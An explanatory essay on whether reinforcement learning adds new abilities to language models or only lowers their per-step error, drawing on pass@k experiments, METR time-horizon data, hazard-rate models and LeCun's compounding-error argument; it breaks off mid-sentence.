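# Does reinforcement learning only lower the error per step? The argument that long-horizon skill is composed from pretrained abilities

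## What does the argument claim?

Developers train a large language model in several stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text, and the result is a base model. Developers then usually fine-tune the base model on example conversations to produce an instruction-tuned model. Reinforcement learning (RL) commonly comes last. In RL, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that earned a reward more likely in future.

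Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches models new abilities or only makes the abilities they gained in pretraining more reliable. The argument is that the second view is consistent with the progress of AI agents, which now complete tasks that take people many hours, because a model that makes fewer errors per step can finish much longer tasks without having learned to do anything new.

### Rewards, agents and two measures

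In the kind of RL at issue, the reward depends only on the final result, and the steps leading to it are not scored separately. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which a program returns 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the model to raise the average reward. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model attempt the same problem several times and scores each attempt against the group's average.

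An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It acts, sees the result, and acts again. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a software bug. The agent searches the code for the function named in the error message, reads the file, edits a few lines and runs the tests. Two tests fail, so it reads the output and edits again. Each search, reading, edit or test run is a step, and a hard bug may take thirty steps or three hundred. RL with a 0/1 reward gives the whole run a 1 if the tests pass at the end and a 0 otherwise.

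The 50% time horizon measures how long a task an AI agent can manage. It comes from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in its collection. For each agent, it then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success as a function of that human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a one-hour horizon therefore fixes about half of the bugs that take a skilled programmer an hour. METR (2026) warns that this doesn't mean the agent can run unattended for an hour, since the unit is human labor, not machine time. In the same note, METR reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*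 (2025). That paper also found evidence that horizons differ by a large factor from one domain to another, so no single number describes what AI can do.

The other measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Researchers estimate it by drawing n attempts at a problem, counting the c correct ones, and computing

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

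With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. With k = 256, the agent tries to fix the bug 256 times, starting from scratch each time, and only one attempt has to succeed, so the measure is closer to a test of whether the model can reach the solution at all.

### The premises

The argument then goes as follows.

1. The base model can already do every kind of step that the long task requires.
2. RL mainly lowers the per-step error (the probability that a step goes wrong, given a correct state before it) and improves error recovery, which means noticing an earlier mistake and repairing it before it ruins the task.
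3. Small changes in the per-step error produce large changes in the horizon.
4. So large gains in horizon can be pure elicitation: training brings out abilities that the model already had and adds none.

If a bug takes thirty steps to fix, an agent that goes wrong at 10% of steps will finish about 4% of the time, and one that goes wrong at 1% will finish about 74% of the time. This arithmetic uses invented error rates and assumes, for simplicity, that steps fail independently and no mistake gets repaired. Someone who looked only at finished repairs would conclude that the second agent can fix this sort of bug and the first can't, even though both can search, read, edit and test.

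Premise 1 depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a single token, the premise is trivially true, because a language model gives some probability to every token. If a step is the entire repair, the premise means that the base model already fixes the bug. The premise is a substantive claim only for steps of intermediate size, such as "find where this value gets set" or "write a patch that handles the empty list". A base model may get such a step right on most attempts, in which case its errors are slips. But if it gets the step wrong nearly every time, it lacks the skill, and the argument fails for any task that needs it.

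The conclusion is only that large gains can be elicitation. Whether the gains of the last two years were elicitation is an empirical question, and the arithmetic about thirty steps is not evidence either way.

There is a further conclusion, about what I'll… 

[Correction: the unfinished sentence above should be deleted; the text continues here.]

The pretraining-ceiling claim is that RL cannot take a model beyond what its pretraining already made possible. The argument also concludes that, if premises 1 to 3 hold, this claim can stay true while horizons grow from minutes to days. Someone who accepts the claim would then have no reason to expect progress to stop at any particular task length.

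### Where the premises come from

The argument is a reconstruction that combines claims held by different people, some of whom would probably reject the rest of it. No known author states it in full.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) offers a version of premise 1, observing that agents often seem to struggle with stringing actions together more than they lack the skills for single steps. But METR was describing finished agents, and their base models may not have had those skills.

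The blog post *rl elicits the procedural art of reasoning* (2025) comes closest to stating the full argument. It argues that base models already have the knowledge and the potential reasoning steps, and that RL teaches them to put these together by learning when to backtrack, how to test a hypothesis, and how to string deductions together. Part of its evidence is an experiment in which RL on a single training example greatly improved a model's math scores. One example is too little to teach a model algebra, so the model presumably knew it already. The post covers premises 1 and 2 but doesn't discuss how errors compound over a long task.

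The clearest source for premise 3 is *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, which argues that marginal gains in single-step accuracy can compound into exponential gains in the length of task that a model completes. Its experiments give the model the knowledge and the plan in order to isolate execution. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew, which complicates the premise. Other work supports the premise less. *h1* (2025) reports that better single-step accuracy may not compound without training on long problems, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found only marginal gains on composed tasks after RL on the single skill.

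### The pass@k experiments

Most of the support for premise 2 and for the ceiling claim comes from a paper by Yue and colleagues, which was a Best Paper Runner-up at NeurIPS, according to their slides. They compared models before and after RL and let each model try every problem many times.

In mathematics, they started from true base models (Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B). They compared these with RL-trained versions that had been trained on two standard sets of mathematics problems and rewarded only for correctness. They tested the models on six benchmarks, from school arithmetic to olympiad problems, with up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem. For code and visual reasoning, they started from models that already had further training after pretraining, as is usual in open-source work, so those comparisons are less direct evidence of what pretraining alone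 provides.

The pattern was the same in all three domains. At k = 1, the RL-trained model scored higher, often by a lot. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting model caught up and then passed it. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On part of a coding benchmark, the RL-trained model solved one problem that its starting model did not.

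Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and measured it as training went on. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Stage of training | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 RL steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
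| 300 RL steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 RL steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

An "RL step" here is one update of the model, not a step of a task. Accuracy on a single attempt more than quadrupled on the training problems, while the share that the model could solve at all fell slightly. This decline was less clear with other RL algorithms. Of the six compared, three matched or slightly beat the base model at pass@256 on the held-out problems. The evidence that RL added almost nothing at large k is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced what the model could solve.

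By contrast, when a smaller model was distilled from the written-out reasoning of a stronger one, its curve rose above the base model's at every k. The ceiling, if there is one, therefore applies to models that learn from their own attempts.

Under GRPO, a problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven update if every attempt at it fails, which would produce such a ceiling. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains, each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (plus a small constant), so if every reward is 0, every score is 0 too. If none of the agent's attempts at the bug passes the tests, RL has no successful run to reinforce.

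In their own experiments, on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, plain RL lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points on average. When the same RL included a few worked solutions from a teacher model, for about twenty problems per round at the edge of what the model could solve, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models. The teacher supplied what was missing, as one would expect from Yue and colleagues' result on distillation, though the gain is sometimes taken as a reason for optimism about RL.

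### Replies

One objection is that the training was too short. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, relay a suggestion by Liu and colleagues that earlier experiments stayed within one domain and stopped after too few updates for real exploration to begin. The run in the table lasted 450 updates, and one of the coding models had 832. But pass@256 was falling as the run went on, so training longer with the same recipe does not look promising. More attempts per problem during training helped somewhat at large k, though the base model still did better. Yue and colleagues call for larger-scale RL and for training with many turns of interaction. Their results are good evidence about small models and modest RL, but weak evidence about the largest training runs.

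Wen and colleagues object that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. Given a thousand attempts at a problem whose answer is a whole number, a base model may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. They therefore count an attempt only if another language model judges that the reasoning is right too. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter RL-trained model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had tested what appears to be the same pair of models on AIME 2024, checking only the final answers, and the base model won at large k.

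I find… 

[Correction: delete the fragment "I find…" above; the text continues here.]

Guessing cannot explain all of the correct answers. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems on the school-arithmetic benchmark and for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024, though the AIME sample is very small. The pattern also held in coding, where it is hard to guess a program that passes a set of unit tests. However, Wen and colleagues cite another group that found a lasting advantage for its RL-trained model on a newer coding benchmark.

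Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer should improve reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to a right answer with probability α, and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β. If p is the share of attempts with sound reasoning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then GRPO's expected score is (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for a sound attempt and −p(α − β)/σ for a flawed one. The first is positive and the second negative, so training shifts weight toward sound reasoning. This is an objection to the ceiling claim, but it is consistent with premise 2, because fewer flawed chains of reasoning is roughly what we would expect to see if the error per step fell.

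Another reply is that mathematics problems with a single written answer are the wrong test of whether RL expands what a model can do. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained an agent that answers questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. Some questions needed two searches, with the second query depending on what the first found. With 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of search, the instruction-tuned model they started from solved 77 of 100 such questions. After RL it solved 81, gaining five and losing one.

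Zhai and colleagues read this as a real expansion, specific to tasks that chain one search into the next. The numbers are too small to support that reading. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The agent also gained five and lost one on questions with two independent searches, so the split was not specific to chained ones. Their analysis of the mechanism suggests elicitation, since RL shifted weight among strategies that the starting model already had.

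On long tasks, even a large, well-established gap at high k would not settle whether reinforcement learning added new skills. Of the two agents discussed earlier, the weaker one, with a 10% error per step, fixes the thirty-step bug in 4% of attempts. It therefore almost certainly succeeds at least once in 256 attempts, and its success rate at that k nearly matches that of the stronger agent, which has a 1% error per step. On a bug of three hundred steps, the same assumptions imply that the weaker agent succeeds about twice in a hundred trillion attempts and the stronger one 5% of the time. No feasible number of attempts closes that gap, even though the weaker agent can do every kind of step the stronger one does. *h1* treats success beyond the starting model at high k as a demonstration of new skills. That inference is fair for short problems, but for long ones premises 1 to 3 predict the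 same gap without any new skill at the level of steps.

### Sharpening and discovery

In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, offer a way to reconcile the two camps by distinguishing sharpening from discovery. In sharpening, RL makes a model more likely to give correct responses that it already gave sometimes. In discovery, RL finds strategies that the base model practically never samples. They accept that much published RL is sharpening, and say this happens when response length is limited to less than about 8,000 tokens, training data is narrow, and rewards are 0/1. Under these conditions, training makes a successful response more probable, so the model samples it more often and training reinforces it again, while the variety of responses declines. The run in the table had a limit of 8,192 tokens, 2,000 problems and a 0/1 reward, so it was at least close to meeting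 those conditions.

They argue that discovery happens when RL trains a model to chain basic skills it already has. It helps if the base model is better at checking a solution than at producing one. Attempts with more rounds of trying, checking and revising then end in a correct answer more often, so they earn more reward, and training lengthens the chains further. The bug-fixing agent's base model, for example, can edit code and recognize a failing test. It seldom repeats these steps eight times before it reports that the job is done, but RL favors the runs that continue longer.

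Whether this is a new ability depends on the definition. It may well be one by the pass@k test, since the base model would almost never produce so long a chain, but it isn't one by premise 1, because the base model could already do each step. People who say "RL discovers new strategies" and people who say "RL only elicits" can therefore be describing the same training run, which explains a good part of the dispute. The remaining question is whether joining the steps is itself a skill that RL has to create.

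### What would refute it

1. Premise 1 fails if a long task requires some kind of step that the base model gets wrong on nearly every attempt, even from a correct state, and that the same model gets right after RL.
2. Premise 2 fails if models whose horizon has grown greatly under RL turn out to have about the same per-step error and the same rate of recovery as before.
3. Premise 3 fails if a real drop in the per-step error leaves the horizon roughly where it was, for instance because errors become more frequent as a run gets longer.
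4. The inference to elicitation fails if a model can have every step and still be unable to join them until RL teaches it to.
5. The further conclusion, that the ceiling forecasts nothing, fails if some measurement of a base model before RL predicts how far RL will extend its horizon.

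## How much longer do tasks get when the error per step falls?

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened earlier, and never repairs a mistake. It then finishes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the longest task that it finishes at a chosen success rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and solve for n:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

This is Proposition 1 of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. When the error per step, e = 1 − p, is small, ln p is almost exactly −e. Since ln 0.5 is about −0.69, the 50% horizon is about 0.69/e steps.

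| Accuracy per step | Error per step | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon (steps) | 99% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.995 | 0.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The error per step is in the denominator, so halving it doubles the horizon at every success rate. In the earlier example, the bug-fixing agent that goes wrong at 10% of steps has a 50% horizon between six and seven steps, and the one that goes wrong at 1% has a 50% horizon of 69 steps. To fix a 300-step bug half the time, an agent could go wrong at no more than about 0.23% of steps.

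The same rule turns shrinking gains in accuracy into steady growth in horizon. Suppose the 50% horizon starts at one step and doubles once per period. After t periods, the accuracy per step has to be

$$p = 2^{-1/2^{t}}.$$

The first doubling of the horizon requires accuracy per step to rise from 50% to 71%, a gain of 21 percentage points. The tenth, from 512 steps to 1,024, requires a rise from 99.86% to 99.93%, or 0.07 points. On a benchmark of single steps, progress would seem to have nearly stopped.

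The formula doesn't explain why horizons have grown exponentially, though. If the error per step halves at a steady rate, the horizon doubles at the same rate, but something else has to explain why the error keeps halving. Calling the tenth gain small is also a little misleading, because those 0.07 points are half of the errors that remained. There is no general reason why removing half of the rare errors should be as easy as removing half of the common ones.

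### The same formula as a case against language models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue that language models of the current kind have no future. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce each token from the tokens before it. In an interview published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he argued that each new token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If these errors are independent, the chance that the answer is still reasonable after n tokens is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. This is pⁿ with p = 1 − e. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the conclusion in September 2025.

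Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the probability of success falls to one half after about 70 tokens when the error per token is 1%, and after about 700 when it is 0.1%. These lengths match those in the table above, which counts steps instead of tokens.

Both sides agree on the algebra, including the effect of halving the error per step. The blog post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a sympathetic summary of LeCun's case, in which halving the error "merely doubles" the length of coherent text. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* instead treats a doubling as a large return on a small gain. As tasks get longer, the success rate goes to zero if e stays fixed, but no task length forces progress to stop if e keeps falling.

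Their real disagreement is about whether e can keep falling, which the formula doesn't address. In the same interview, LeCun gives a separate reason for doubt. He says that developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the prompts outside this set are far too numerous to cover. This argument concerns unfamiliar inputs, and it would apply to short answers as much as to long ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise holds that compounding errors capture only part of the worry that these models may be unable to plan. A model that cannot plan lacks a skill, and making fewer slips would not supply it.

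### Uneven errors and repaired errors

LeCun's argument and Proposition 1 both assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that no error is ever repaired. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* adopts these assumptions only for illustration, and LeCun calls independence "a very strong assumption".

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that (1 − e)ⁿ averages over tokens that are very unlike each other. On its account, a small number of key tokens carry the overall coherence of a text, and the rest are almost never wrong. With k key tokens out of n, the probability of a correct text is

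$$P \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{\,n-k}.$$

Uneven error rates alone barely change the chance that a whole text comes out right. If a text of 10,000 tokens has an error rate of 0.5% on each of 100 key tokens and one in a million on each of the others, it comes out right about 60% of the time. If the same expected number of errors were spread evenly over all 10,000 tokens, the chance would still be about 60%.

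The gentler decay depends on a further claim, that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If a text of 20,000 tokens has 200 key tokens, success falls to 36%. If the number instead grows with the square root of the length, success falls only to 48%. The paper allows for several growth rates, including one where the number eventually stops growing.

For long tasks, it is harder to believe that the number of decisions that matter grows slowly with the length of the task. Two days of debugging probably involve about twice as many of these decisions as one day.

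The objection about repair is stronger. A commenter on *Contra LeCun* points out that a model that reasons in writing can state a wrong answer, notice the mistake and replace it. The probability of being wrong then falls as the text gets longer, which is impossible under the formula.

Another commenter defends a different version of LeCun's claim, arguing that if a model's probabilities differ at all from those of human writing, a long output from the model will be exponentially less likely to appear in human writing than a typical human text of the same length. The post's author replies that this is true of almost any two sources of long sequences, and that what matters is whether the output makes sense. That seems right, since a bug usually has many acceptable fixes and whether the tests pass doesn't depend on how probable the transcript was.

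The summary that *Contra LeCun* quotes also traces the problem to imitation, because a model trained only to imitate human text has seen few of its own mistakes and even fewer corrections of them. Fixing this would require an enormous collection of such mistakes with the right continuations, which the summary describes as unlikely ever to exist. RL comes close to producing one, because the model trains on its own attempts, including those in which it made a mistake and recovered.

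Formal work still often leaves out repair. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that adding tokens to two sequences never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an earlier error. This is reasonable for text that someone will read from beginning to end, but not for the bug-fixing agent, which can keep editing the same line until the test passes and is rewarded for the final state of the code. Miranda therefore proposes taking a model with some chance of recovery at each step, fitting it to data on success and task length, and checking whether it does better than (1 − e)ⁿ.

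Repairing errors makes the true horizon longer than the formula implies, but declining accuracy over long runs shortens it. Only data on real agents can show the net effect.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, not by how many steps they involve. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses minutes of human work as its unit and applies survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. The central quantity is the hazard rate, which here is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far.

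The simplest possibility is that the hazard is constant. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon, T₅₀, is the agent's half-life:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

This is pⁿ with n counting minutes instead of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. A 60-minute task has the same chance of success as six 10-minute tasks in a row, so there is no need to define what counts as a step.

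Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results about as well overall as METR's own logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should also be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered that ratio, 0.25, close enough given the noise. A hazard that is constant within each task but falls steadily across newer models would also explain why METR found nearly the same doubling time for both horizons, 212 days at 50% and 213 at 80%.

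From the fit, Ord tentatively inferred that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. If so, the formula would describe real agents as well as hypothetical ones. He noticed that people were an exception, because their success declined more slowly than a constant hazard allows. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would be about 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%.

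In February 2026, Ord gave up the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This adds a shape parameter, k:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}.$$

The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were mostly around 0.6 for models and about 0.37 for people. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so Ord did not treat the better fit as decisive. He changed his mind because the estimate for every model was below 1 by a statistically significant amount.

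As models improved over the years, the shape hardly changed. The scale parameter did, which lowers the hazard by the same proportion at every point of a task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) offers some support from a different method. It held out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted the results on that family from the other tasks. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models predicted best, which suggests that any differences in slope between models are mostly noise.

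This is roughly what we would expect if agents improved by making fewer errors of the same kinds. The horizon may grow even more than the simple formula implies. If the hazard falls within each run, with a shape parameter of 0.6, then halving it at every point of the task multiplies the 50% horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2. To double the horizon, the hazard would need to fall by only about a third.

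### A check on two recent models

The ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons allows a simple check. Under a Weibull curve, the 80% horizon is T₅₀ × 0.322^(1/k). The online post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, which quotes METR's announcement, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. METR's later analysis implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, on a larger set. The three predictions in the table are calculated from the formula; neither Ord nor METR reported them.

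| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 4 h 49 min | 11 h 59 min |
| 80% horizon predicted with constant hazard (k = 1) | 93 min | 231 min |
| 80% horizon predicted with k = 0.6 | 44 min | 109 min |
| 80% horizon predicted with k = 0.37, as for people | 14 min | 34 min |
| METR's 80% horizon | 27 min | about 70 min |

Assuming a constant hazard overestimates the 80% horizon by a factor of more than three for both models. A shape parameter of 0.6 gives a closer estimate, but one that is still more than 50% too high. A shape a little under 0.5 would reproduce METR's figures. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like shape for this reason, and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was close to that of other agents.

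Part of the explanation may be that METR reads the 80% and 50% horizons off the same fitted logistic curve. Such a curve implies almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. To show the size of the effect, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results.

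The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* takes the fitted curve too literally when it concludes from the gap between the two horizons that the model is mainly strong on longer tasks. In March 2026, after publishing the Opus 4.5 figures, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too shallow. That mistake cannot be the main cause of the gap, because the Opus 4.6 figures include the correction and show much the same gap.

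If METR gives all models the same slope, the 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6 are about 8 hours 20 minutes and 96 minutes. Their ratio is 0.19, which corresponds to a shape of about 0.7. Both methods therefore give evidence against a constant hazard, but the shape could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.7. There is also little data on long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper confidence limit on Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 4.4 times the estimate on the original tasks and 2.3 times the estimate on the larger set. Only five of the 31 tasks in the larger set that take eight hours or more have measured human times.

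The choice of curve matters most when a job requires high reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 implies about 15 seconds. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the one from METR's type of curve, although the two curves fit the data about equally well. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because a good estimate would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

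### Safer runs or easier tasks?

A falling hazard could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail at each step as a run proceeds. In debugging, for example, finding the cause is often the hard part, and an agent that has found it may have only routine work left. Agents might also get better at noticing their own mistakes once they have test results.

But the hazard can appear to fall even if no run gets safer as it goes on, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose that half of the tasks at every length have a hazard of 0.2% per minute and the other half have 2%. The agent completes 59% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks shared a single constant hazard, that rate would imply 35% for two-hour tasks. The agent instead completes 44%, the average of 79% on the easy tasks and 9% on the hard ones.

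A success curve can't distinguish these explanations, because every Weibull curve with a shape below 1 is mathematically identical to some mixture of constant-hazard curves. METR's success rates show whether runs passed, but not at what point the failed ones went wrong. The explanations still have different implications for the horizon. If tasks only differ in difficulty, halving each task's hazard exactly doubles the horizon, as in the simple formula. The factor of 3.2 applies only if the hazard falls as a run proceeds.

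Repeated attempts at the same task show how consistent a model's results are, which a success curve leaves out. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, then with a constant hazard and six attempts per task, only about 3% to 7% of tasks in this range would come out the same way every time. The actual share was about two thirds, so the differences in difficulty between tasks must be large.

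*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical re-analysis, estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for the models as an average task 4.7 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it puts the 80% horizon at about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task drawn at random. The ratio of the 21-minute figure to METR's 50% horizon of 59 minutes is 0.36, close to the 0.32 expected under constant hazard. This comparison is only suggestive because it combines numbers from two different analyses, but it fits the idea that much of the apparent fall in hazard comes from mixing easy and hard tasks.

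Some of the measured spread comes from errors in the human times. METR estimates that four-fifths of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that four-fifths of its estimates for untimed tasks are within a factor of four. In a reply to the re-analysis, a statistician who works with METR suggests that including the untimed tasks exaggerated the spread. A similar model of his gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's published ones. But errors in the human times cannot explain the GPT-5 results, because an agent that fails a task every time fails it regardless of the length METR assigned.

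The same doubt applies to the contrast between the shape parameters, 0.6 for models and 0.37 for people. METR's human curve pools people of different ability, which would produce a falling hazard even if each person's hazard were constant, whereas each model has its own curve. The shape parameters alone therefore do not show that people are better at repairing their mistakes, though Ord still thinks there is probably some important gap between people and agents.

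The tasks that GPT-5 failed every time are the hardest to explain by random slips. An agent that slips now and then should sometimes finish a two-hour task. If it never does, either the task contains far more chances to slip than its length suggests, or it includes a step the agent cannot do.

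## Are the failures slips, or steps the model cannot do?

Premise 1 requires that a base model fails at long tasks because of slips rather than missing skills, which are kinds of step it gets wrong nearly every time. A success curve can't distinguish between these causes, even for an agent that often succeeds.

Suppose an agent's success rate on tasks of n steps is 0.98ⁿ, so it completes about half of all 34-step tasks. It may have a 2% chance of slipping at each step, whatever the step is. Or it may do 98% of the kinds of step perfectly and never do the other 2% correctly, so it fails every task that includes one of those. Averaged over many tasks, both explanations give the same curve.

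### A pool of subtasks

Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, uses the missing-skill account to explain why time horizons have grown. In his model, a domain such as software engineering has a large pool of possible subtasks, and each task draws some of them. Tasks that take people longer have usually drawn more. If P is the fraction of the pool that the agent cannot yet do, and a task draws t subtasks at random, the chance of success is

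$$S(t) = (1-P)^t.$$

This is the formula from Proposition 1 with P in place of the error per step, so halving P doubles the horizon. But to halve P, the agent has to learn half of the subtasks it couldn't do, so only the slip account supports the view that reinforcement learning purely elicits abilities the model already has. Sourbut thinks P has shrunk mainly because developers have trained on more data.

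The two accounts imply different results when an agent repeats the same task. On a 34-step task, an agent that slips at 2% of steps succeeds in about five runs out of ten, while an agent whose only problem is missing skills succeeds in all ten if it has the skills the task needs and in none if it doesn't. GPT-5's results on repeated attempts suggest that finished agents have both problems.

Sourbut qualifies his model by allowing that an agent may succeed at some subtasks only sometimes, and that longer tasks may repeat similar work instead of drawing new subtasks. Repetition makes a large difference. Suppose that a 300-step bug involves only 40 distinct kinds of step. An agent that cannot do 2% of kinds still fixes 45% of such bugs, because it fails only if it cannot do one of the 40. An agent that can do every kind but slips at 2% of steps fixes 0.2% of them. Missing skills would therefore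 be another reason for success to fall more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard implies.

### Why whole runs cannot decide

Running the same task many times can show whether failures are slips or steps the model cannot do, but only if the agent sometimes succeeds. Base models almost never finish a long agent task, and either explanation could account for that.

An agent can do every kind of step and still almost never finish a long task, as with the 300-step bug earlier. At 90% accuracy per step, it completes a 200-step task about 7 times in 10 billion, so it would need about a billion runs for an even chance of one success. At 99.9%, it succeeds 82% of the time. A base model that could not do one of the steps at all would also fail a pass@k test with any practical number of runs, so a large gain in reliability would look like a new ability on that test.

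We can also run the calculation in reverse to find which levels of accuracy per step a result rules out. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a 200-step task, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its accuracy per step is below about 97.8%. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time would fail all 256 attempts more than half the time. Real agents repair some mistakes, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates for any particular model.

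Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured probabilities directly in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* and found a similar gap between steps and runs. For runs on command-line tasks, they calculated how likely each action was under the pre-RL model. The negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable actions, averaged 12.2 for the RL-trained model's actions and 10.3 for the pre-RL model's own, and the two distributions overlapped substantially. Over a whole successful run, however, the log-likelihood ratio between the two models reached about 228, which means the RL-trained model gave its own run a probability about 10⁹⁹ times as high as the pre-RL model did.

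That ratio is for the exact wording of every response, including the reasoning. Many other wordings would also have completed the task, so it is not the ratio of their success rates. But the ratio still shows that modest differences at each turn can make a particular long run practically impossible to sample.

### Repeating a step from the same state

A better test is to repeat single steps. Researchers can start the base model from a state that a correct run has reached, for example with the failing test identified and the right file open, let it take the next step, then restore the state and repeat. If the model gets the step right on most attempts, its errors there are slips. If it fails nearly every time, it lacks the skill, or at least cannot use it in that state.

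This also takes little compute, since ten attempts at each of 200 steps add up to 2,000 steps, the same number as in ten full runs. If the model gets a step right 90% of the time, it would fail ten times in a row only once in 10 billion tests. Even if it gets the step right only 30% of the time, it would fail all ten attempts only about 3% of the time.

The same repetition can improve performance without any training. Suppose that, at each step, the agent takes five independent answers from the same state and goes with the majority. If each answer is right with probability 0.9, the majority is right with probability

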